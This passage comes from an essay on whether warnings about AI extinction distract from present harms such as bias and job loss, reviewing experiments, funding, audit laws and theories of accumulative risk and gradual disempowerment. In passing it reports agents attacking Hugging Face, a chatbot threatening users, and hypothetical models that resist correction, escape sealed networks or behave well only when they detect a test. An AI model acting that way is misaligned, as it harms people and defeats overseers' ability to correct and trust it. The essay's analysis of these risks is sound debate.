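Their answer about companies is also dated. One of their main examples is from February 2024, when Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were publicly calling for slower development, so it is now easier to argue that companies frame the discussion around future risks.

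Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger does not always come at the expense of another. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about discrimination may want engineers to remove biased and abusive material from a model's training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

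That is a fair verdict on *Nature*'s argument, though a lack of evidence for an effect is weaker than evidence against it. But Mollick's argument doesn't depend on any of the four effects, so he could accept every answer in the table and still say that people who spend all day discussing the end of the world have no time left to discuss jobs.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

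Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality of writing.

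Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi called this "capability", but realised that it might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

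The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. A positive number means more concern.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
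| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if none of the 69 effects were real, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted P values correct for this.

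The headlines clearly made people more worried about existential risk, but only by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 7 per cent of the range. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, most of the seven results for those risks should have been negative. Six are positive, and although only one of the six is statistically convincing, they give no sign that concern about immediate harms fell. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause harm now.

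The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have less impact. This result looked strong before the correction, and its adjusted P value of 0.051 misses the usual threshold of 0.05 so narrowly that this alone is a weak reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the effect did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British and none of those in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not check whether the effect was real among Britons. The experiment is worth repeating in Britain.

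In Study 3, participants thought existential risks much less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. This is probably because the scale was too short, not because they considered human extinction no worse than biased decisions or lost jobs. Someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 has only two points left to show how much worse extinction would be.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. This is a reasonable conclusion about concern, but people can remain concerned about a problem while paying it no attention. A woman who has read only about killer robots for a week may have forgotten about biased hiring software. If a researcher asks her to rate her concern about it from 1 to 10, the question reminds her of it, and she may give the same 8 as before. The experiment would then find no distraction, even though she had not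 thought about the software all week.

Participants could also give every risk a 10, whereas editors, foundations and parliaments have to choose between risks. In terms of the earlier formula, Δ*b* = Δ*c* − Δ*a*, the experiment let the total, *c*, grow as much as participants liked, but the distraction argument is most plausible where the total is limited. The experiment also showed participants only five headlines in one sitting. Three years of news about the end of humanity might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it.

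### Laws, grants and airtime

Most of the available evidence on what institutions do dates from 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement had just made existential risk widely known. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. President Trump has since revoked the order. They also note that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

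Some grants for work on present harms increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million to address present harms from AI.

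These figures make it hard to believe that talk of extinction did immediate, disastrous damage to work on present harms. They can't rule out a smaller loss, because nobody knows what would have happened without that talk. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have increased attention to discrimination by ten units, and talk of extinction took away four. An observer would see an increase of six and conclude that nothing had been lost. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a grant from August may reflect their thinking in the spring.

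The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence that talk of extinction does draw attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues complained in 2024 that the summit and a similar G7 process had left a "visibility gap" between the harm AI was already doing and the speculative risks that governments preferred to discuss. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, much as climate summits deal with warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. This explains the choice of topics, but campaigners against biased software still had only one roundtable out of four. Whether they lost anything depends on whether governments would otherwise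 have held a summit about bias, and perhaps they would have held no summit at all.

At least one prominent critic has changed his mind about the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi published their paper in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said publicly that he had been wrong about it, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions that try to influence policy. He says the safety and ethics coalitions have benefited from each other in many cases since Biden's executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is one man's reading of recent politics, but it carries more weight than it would from the Future of Life Institute because he is sceptical of AI doom.

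In the autumn of 2026, the alarm over Coxon's resignation gave critics of the alarm a good deal of airtime. Gebru spoke to *Democracy Now!* and CNN, and NPR invited Dekeyser to discuss whether AI could kill us all. Without the scare, NPR might not have asked him about AI that week. But when the interviewer, Rascoe, asked about present harms, he mentioned data centres that leave people without clean water or with higher bills, and she then moved on to bioweapons.

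A single interview proves little, but it shows a kind of distraction that surveys and grant totals would not detect. Critics may be heard more often and still spend most of their time answering questions someone else chose. Ball makes a similar complaint on Bender's behalf, saying that the media are too ready to believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Researchers could test this by counting the minutes of coverage each subject gets and recording which subject prompted the interview.

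### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

If attention is scarce, concern about present harms could also distract people from catastrophe, and some people who fear extinction complain that it does. They think the Trump administration, which dislikes campaigns against bias, has come to associate the word "safety" with them, and that this makes officials unwilling to hear warnings about more powerful systems. If they are right, officials are rejecting one cause because it resembles another, which is a different problem from limited attention.

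The results that Hoes and Gilardi discuss concern only headlines about existential risk, so they do not show whether stories about present harms draw attention away from extinction. The two effects need not be the same. A frightening story about extinction might make someone more suspicious of AI in general, while a story about a biased hiring program might make AI seem like an ordinary product with ordinary faults.

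There is better evidence about which subjects persuade people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so nobody could rate every message highly.

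Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, which suggests that people don't ignore a disaster just because it is very large. They may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a machine that takes over the world.

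The ranking is not very precise, because three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one strange message, in which someone said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs.

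Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations and want stronger measures against AI risks, including extinction, so this result is unfavourable to their own cause. To explain it, they suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and take less interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test did not examine any of them.

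They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of Adam Raine. This counts against the distraction argument, at least as it applies to the public. Extinction had not captured much of the public's attention by then, and reports of a present harm drew interest that the famous scientists' warning had not. But those figures come from a year before Coxon's thread, and the alarm in 2026 was much greater.

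None of this shows that attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. The message test measured which message people preferred, not whether reading about jobs made them less worried about extinction. Its design also meant that a preference for one message counted against another, whereas Hoes and Gilardi let participants worry about everything at once. Neither design shows how people divide their attention outside a study.

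Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk to the public about jobs, children and relationships, and use the resulting pressure to win laws that reduce AI risks more generally. If people who fear extinction follow this advice, they will deliberately talk less about extinction, hoping to do more to prevent it. The plan works only if the laws parents and workers demand also make the most powerful systems safer. A ban on romantic chatbots for children might satisfy many parents, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

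## Shared causes and shared remedies

Many people reject the second premise of the argument for a forced choice, which is that present harms and future risks need different work. Baum wrote in 2016 that people could already take some actions that would address both.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rely on path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to restrict later ones. Suppose a country sets up an AI regulator to deal with biased hiring software, and lets it demand records only from companies that sell software to employers. Five years later, a laboratory's unreleased model breaks into a hospital's computers. The regulator can't demand the laboratory's records, and parliament has to pass a new law. So people who fear catastrophe have good reason to care how politicians deal with hiring software now.

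Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also think that people who work on present harms could benefit from the forecasts and contingency plans of people who worry about the long term. This benefit looks smaller. A forecast about AGI won't help a lawyer prove that a hiring program is biased, although it might help her avoid backing a law that will be out of date in three years. Acting early is also difficult. As the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980, people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, so many businesses and governments depend on it that it is hard to change.

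Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two kinds of work competed for money, researchers or media coverage. Most of the money for advanced AI safety then came from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, who would probably not have paid for safety work that applied only to present systems. She described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The field was also too small to have taken many researchers away from other work. Only media coverage bothered her, and she would have been very happy if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether, because their Terminator stories led AI researchers to dismiss the real arguments.

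Her point about funding counts against premise 3, that effort spent on one concern is lost to the other. It doesn't show that the two kinds of work are the same, and if anything suggests the opposite, since donors who will pay for only one kind evidently see a difference. It also applies better to private donors than to governments, which pay for both kinds out of the same taxes. But Krakovna did name some shared work, such as interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model). She concluded that people who care about current and future AI safety are "natural allies".

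### Three shared causes

Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a *Time* essay, that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. They had helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect its signatures, and they were answering the complaint that the statement distracted from present harms.

One shared cause is that developers often give a system a goal that differs from what they want. Brauner and Chan describe a program that was supposed to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. If two patients are equally ill, but last year's care cost $10,000 for one and $7,000 for the other, such a program puts the first ahead of the second.

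The paperclip machine has the same fault in an extreme form. The health-care program's developers could correct it by choosing a better measure of illness, but the paperclip machine would be able to prevent a correction and would have a reason to do so. Experience with hospital software offers little help with that problem.

Another shared cause is that nobody can properly inspect many of these systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that ethics researchers working on "transparency" and safety researchers working on "interpretability" both face this problem. They suggest that auditors could use interpretability tools to look for bias. The two fields still need different explanations. A rejected job applicant wants a reason she can understand and dispute, such as that her postcode counted against her, while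 a safety researcher wants to know whether a model that gives helpful answers is secretly pursuing some other goal.

Brauner and Chan also blame competition and weak accountability, which encourage companies to release systems before checking them. Microsoft, for example, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. Their other example, that the Dutch tax office replaced human judgment with AI to be more efficient, is weaker because officials still examined the claims that the model flagged.

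A shared cause does not guarantee a shared remedy. Smoking causes both lung cancer and house fires. If people smoke less, there will be less of both, but smoke alarms only help with fires. Similarly, stricter liability for companies that release AI in haste would reduce both present harms and the risk of future catastrophe, while a method for removing bias from a hiring program would mainly reduce a present harm.

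### An audit, step by step

Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to examine AI companies' practices. They say auditing has already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could catch future systems that evade human control or copy themselves.

A law could require AI companies to open their models to independent auditors, report serious incidents within 15 days and obey a regulator's orders to fix faults. In this hypothetical example, an employment agency uses one company's general-purpose model to choose applicants for interview. The table uses invented numbers to show how the law would apply to both problems.

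| Stage | Discrimination | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Auditors see the model, its training records and its past decisions | Auditors see the model, its training records and the company's security measures |
| Test | Submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name | Give the model 1,000 chances to break out of a sealed computer network |
| Alarming result | 300 interviews for typically white names, 210 for typically Black ones | A single escape |
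| Incident report | A pattern across many complaints | A break-in on a known date |
| Order | Stop using the model and reconsider the rejected applicants | Keep the model isolated until the company has fixed the fault |

The first and last stages need much the same legal powers for both problems. METR's investigators could count the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI gave them access. Under this law, they would not need the company's permission. Both kinds of audit also become worthless if the company can choose a friendly auditor.

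The tests, however, have almost nothing in common. Roytburg and Miller call the two fields' empirical standards "almost entirely disjoint". Safety researchers mostly use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, while ethics researchers audit systems for hidden bias. Comparing a model's responses to a thousand pairs of job applications doesn't test for hacking, and a model that never leaves its sealed network may still prefer white applicants. Roytburg and Miller propose a joint benchmark, which would still consist of two tests, one of whether a model treats groups fairly and one of whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). This would stop a company from boasting about one result while hiding the other.

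Good news is also harder to trust in the second test. In the first, a gap of 90 interviews in 1,000 is far too large to be chance, and a gap of two or three would be reassuring. But suppose the model never escapes in 1,000 attempts. If its true probability of escaping were 0.3 per cent each time, the chance of seeing no escapes would be

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or one in 20. So the auditors cannot confidently rule out a rate of 3 in 1,000, which over a million similar attempts would mean 3,000 escapes. And a capable model might behave well only because it has detected the test. A hiring program will not do this by itself, although a dishonest company could design it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

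Incident reporting works better when an AI system escapes than when it discriminates. Each rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the agency using the system may not know that anything is wrong. A duty to report incidents would therefore produce no reports of discrimination unless the regulator collected complaints from many people and compared them.

The law's scope matters even more than its tests. A law covering only products on sale would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, and one covering only the most powerful models would have excluded the Dutch tax office's software. Brauner and Chan's proposal that governments monitor large uses of computing power would also overlook cases like the Dutch one, since a benefits office can ruin lives with an ordinary computer. One law can serve both purposes, but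 legislators have to plan for both, and the regulator needs two kinds of specialist.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

People can support such a law without settling which danger is worse. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute open. They think it suits cases where the dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

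Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas suggest four areas where the near-term and long-term AI communities could support the same policies: rules about publishing research that others might misuse, limits on military AI, measures against AI disinformation, and protection from hidden surveillance and manipulation. In the last area, one person could support restrictions to protect citizens' privacy today, and another could support the same restrictions out of fear that a future government would use these tools to fix its values in place forever.

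Stix and Maas also argue that experts who quarrel in public lose influence. In 2003, a bitter debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on common standards for genetic engineering, and scientists who opposed missile defence kept to shared goals and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but three examples chosen to illustrate the argument cannot show that unity made the difference.

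Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement between the two groups may suddenly collapse because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

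The audit law is specific enough, but if the regulator can afford only ten inspectors, it must still decide how many to send to employment agencies and how many to AI laboratories. People who agree on the law can get it passed, but they will still have to argue about priority when the regulator draws up its budget.

The two groups will also disagree about the details of some measures. DAIR wants companies to disclose their model designs, while someone who fears that others will copy a dangerous model may want its design kept secret. Both could sign a statement in favour of responsible publication and still disagree about a law requiring companies to publish designs.

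### How much the two communities already share

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure how often the two communities work together. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5 per cent of the selected papers matched keywords from both their safety list and their ethics list. Among authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within the same community, compared with about 50 per cent if authors had chosen their partners at random.

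But the figure of 83.1 per cent seems to leave out many people. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 collaborations are 83.1 per cent of the total of 591, so the calculation includes only two groups of authors. Yet 51 per cent of the authors had used keywords from both lists, so Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded them or assigned each of them to one side. Some of these authors may have little interest in the other field, since a single keyword was enough to class them as mixed, but the divide is probably less sharp than 83.1 per cent suggests.

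Roytburg and Miller also claim that the links between the communities depend on very few people. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors (the abstract mistakenly says 5 per cent of papers) lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the effect arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, which would be true without any divide.

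In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed AI safety papers that they had found by November 2023, and sorted them by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would let people correct it. They conclude that much safety research concerns practical problems of current systems, and that treating the field as a campaign against extinction drives away people who could contribute.

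The review's method favours this conclusion, because its search terms included "robust", a common word in ordinary engineering. The review also left out the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, as it acknowledges. And research on current systems does not necessarily address injustice, since a program that can read blurred photographs may still discriminate. The review is good evidence that "AI safety" covers far more than extinction, but weak evidence that safety researchers do the work that ethics researchers want.

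### People who refuse the alliance

Emily Bender rejects the idea that the two groups belong together. In a 2023 post, the opening of which appears on OODA Loop, she objects to journalists' talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics and calls it ahistorical. She seems to be right on this point, since a schism divides people who were once united and the two communities had mostly separate origins. She has also said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, the reverse of Krakovna's phrase. She sees the first group as powerful latecomers who ignore what critics of AI have been saying for years.

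Bristow and colleagues report some reasons for the resentment. Companies have punished people who drew attention to algorithmic harms, and some of those companies now invest in work on existential risk or at least say they support it. Some ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers made what seems a small concession and admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

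An audit law might still help both causes despite Bender's history, and people can vote for the same law without liking each other. But if Bender publicly allied herself with people whose fears she considers fantasies, she would lend them credibility, which they might use to win money and influence for work she thinks useless. Häggström objects that ethics researchers who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that their explanations tend to be weak when they do. If he is right, Bender should worry less about lending those fears credibility.

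Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideology behind work on existential risk. They call it "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements overlap, and several look forward to technology that will transform humanity or carry it into space. Gebru and Torres trace them to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human species by controlling who has children. They argue that these ideas have inspired both the race to build AGI and the fear of AGI.

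Critics of the acronym TESCREAL, including some outside AI safety, reply that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. The second reply is correct in that someone can want to stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus without having any opinion about settling the galaxy. But the ideology does matter when people decide what a "safe" AI should do. Someone who wants a safe machine so that it can replace humanity with something better has a different goal from someone who wants to keep humans roughly as they are. Bristow and colleagues recommend separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that people can reject a conception without giving up on AI safety. They add that even critics of the TESCREAL ideology admit they are unsure how many AI developers believe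 in it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are easier to imagine in a broad coalition, although they reject the central fear of many safety researchers. In a 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that warnings of extinction by AI are sincere but wrong, and harmful to AI safety. But they agree that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019 an international report warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments ignored most such advice, and even after COVID they funded only a fraction of what was necessary.

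Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as amplifying existing dangers. They object to treating AI-assisted bioterrorism as an "AI safety" problem to solve by aligning the model, and they want society to become more resilient. Dario Amodei has claimed that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wording somewhat hyperbolic, but they take the claim quite seriously and think cybersecurity researchers should study the possibility.

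This kind of resilience is a shared remedy. If a hospital repairs its software and can keep working when its network fails, its patients are safer from criminals this year and from rogue AI agents later. A safety movement could welcome everyone who wants such measures, including people who think superintelligence is a fantasy, or admit only those who fear it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* favours opening up. It attributes the movement's isolation to years of working privately with researchers, executives and policymakers, and suggests that safety advocates may have to give up some control over their message.

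Members of a broad coalition would still disagree about superintelligence, and that disagreement affects how much they can expect resilience to achieve. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and will eventually become so capable that their judgments about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. If so, the hospital's repairs might not keep such a system out for long, though they would still have protected patients from ordinary criminals in the meantime.

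## Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Present harms and future catastrophe can share a remedy even if they are unrelated. Some writers go further and argue that present harms can themselves grow into a catastrophe. If they are right, fighting disinformation today may already help prevent the collapse of civilisation, and it is partly false that present harms and future risks need different work.

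### One blow or many

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the fullest version of this claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She defines decisive risk as the risk of one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by the paperclip machine. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken a society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

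A simple formula, which is not hers, shows how the accumulation works:

P(collapse) = P(shock) × P(no recovery, given the shock).

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a severe shock in the next decade. If a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to recover from such a shock, the risk of permanent collapse is 1 in 5,000. If years of disinformation and mistrust raise that chance to 1 in 100, the risk of collapse rises to 1 in 500, even though the shock is no more likely.

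Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

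In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Efforts to restore order fail because many people no longer believe anything the authorities say. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

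Each step is easy to imagine, but the scenario is an awkward example of the theory. Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Much of the damage therefore comes from a single event, as in a decisive catastrophe.

The last step is the least certain, because civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered, partly because the same connections let countries share vaccines and research. The pandemic is therefore better evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere than that it can become permanent.

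### Making other catastrophes likelier

Present AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that has some other immediate cause. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it would not be one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

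One proposed pathway to catastrophe is that social media weakens the public response to a pandemic. Platforms earn money from advertising, so their recommendation software promotes posts that hold people's attention, which angry or frightening posts do well. Users increasingly see posts that confirm what they already believe. False stories spread, trust in governments falls, and when a dangerous virus appears, fewer people agree to isolate or be vaccinated.

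A small drop in vaccination can make an outbreak grow instead of dying away. For example, a virus might spread from each infected person to four others when nobody is immune. If 80 per cent of people take a vaccine that always works, each case causes 0.8 new ones and the outbreak dies away. If false stories reduce this to 70 per cent, each case causes 1.2 and the outbreak grows. But even an uncontrolled pandemic would probably not end humanity unless the virus were far deadlier than COVID, and people might be much more willing to take a vaccine against a virus like that.

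An AI arms race could also lead to nuclear war. Rivalry over AI makes two nuclear powers more suspicious of each other, and AI may make it easier for each to break into the other's computers. If the rivalry becomes military, one of them may strike first. Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight and cause worldwide famine, though the RAND study mentioned earlier ruled out extinction by nuclear war. The same race could also tempt developers to neglect safety when they build AGI, which is what many future-first thinkers fear.

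Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest a ranking but give no probabilities. In their diagram, tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while government surveillance of citizens leads only to a lasting repressive regime. They therefore judge tension between states particularly important and surveillance less so, though they stress that this ranking is uncertain. Counting sources is a crude method, since one likely route could matter more than five unlikely ones.

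Their ranking would not please Timnit Gebru either, since anyone who accepted it would talk even more about rivalry between countries.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that people might mistake for prosperity. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

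If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need them. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. This can happen even if nobody builds a machine with evil intentions and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments depend less on taxes from citizens and can take less notice of what citizens want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. It could use those taxes to pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make citizens dependent on the state when it no longer depended on them.

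Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could lead to extinction.

So far, the economic part of this has not happened. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century, through a great deal of automation. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. In one simple model of theirs, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, a stable labour share today is not very reassuring, but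 the theory's most important prediction is also still untested.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the theory to the chatbots people already use. Teams of people and chatbots will probably compete with other people before AI systems do so on their own. A newspaper might replace six reporters with two who let a chatbot choose the angle of every story. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work expresses values that people working alone would not have chosen, culture may begin to drift away from what people want. Researchers can already study whether chatbots affect people's work in this way, and how often.

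Many of the early steps toward disempowerment, however, are not harms. A lonely man may be glad of his AI companion, and a family may save money by using AI instead of a lawyer. Someone who fears disempowerment may therefore have to oppose uses of AI that the users like, while ordinary campaigns against present harms defend people who know they have been hurt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback that makes these gradual scenarios worse but leave out the resistance that would slow them down. His examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be as uniform across countries as the theory suggests, because the European Union, with its stronger protection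 for workers, may absorb the shock better than the United States.

The objection makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but resistance can fail, as it did when the Luddites opposed the power loom. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and fear that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it. Jedlička himself thinks that the mere expectation of powerful AI could divide societies into hostile camps, and a society in violent conflict would be less able to survive other threats.

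### Whether curing human failings would be enough

In these accounts, greed, carelessness and weak government cause much of the damage. Swoboda and colleagues find in the popular media the idea that people should therefore correct those failings and stop worrying about superintelligence. They reconstruct it as the Argument from Human Frailty, where frailties include ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals. Slightly simplified, the argument goes as follows.

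1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
4. They have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

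Therefore there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

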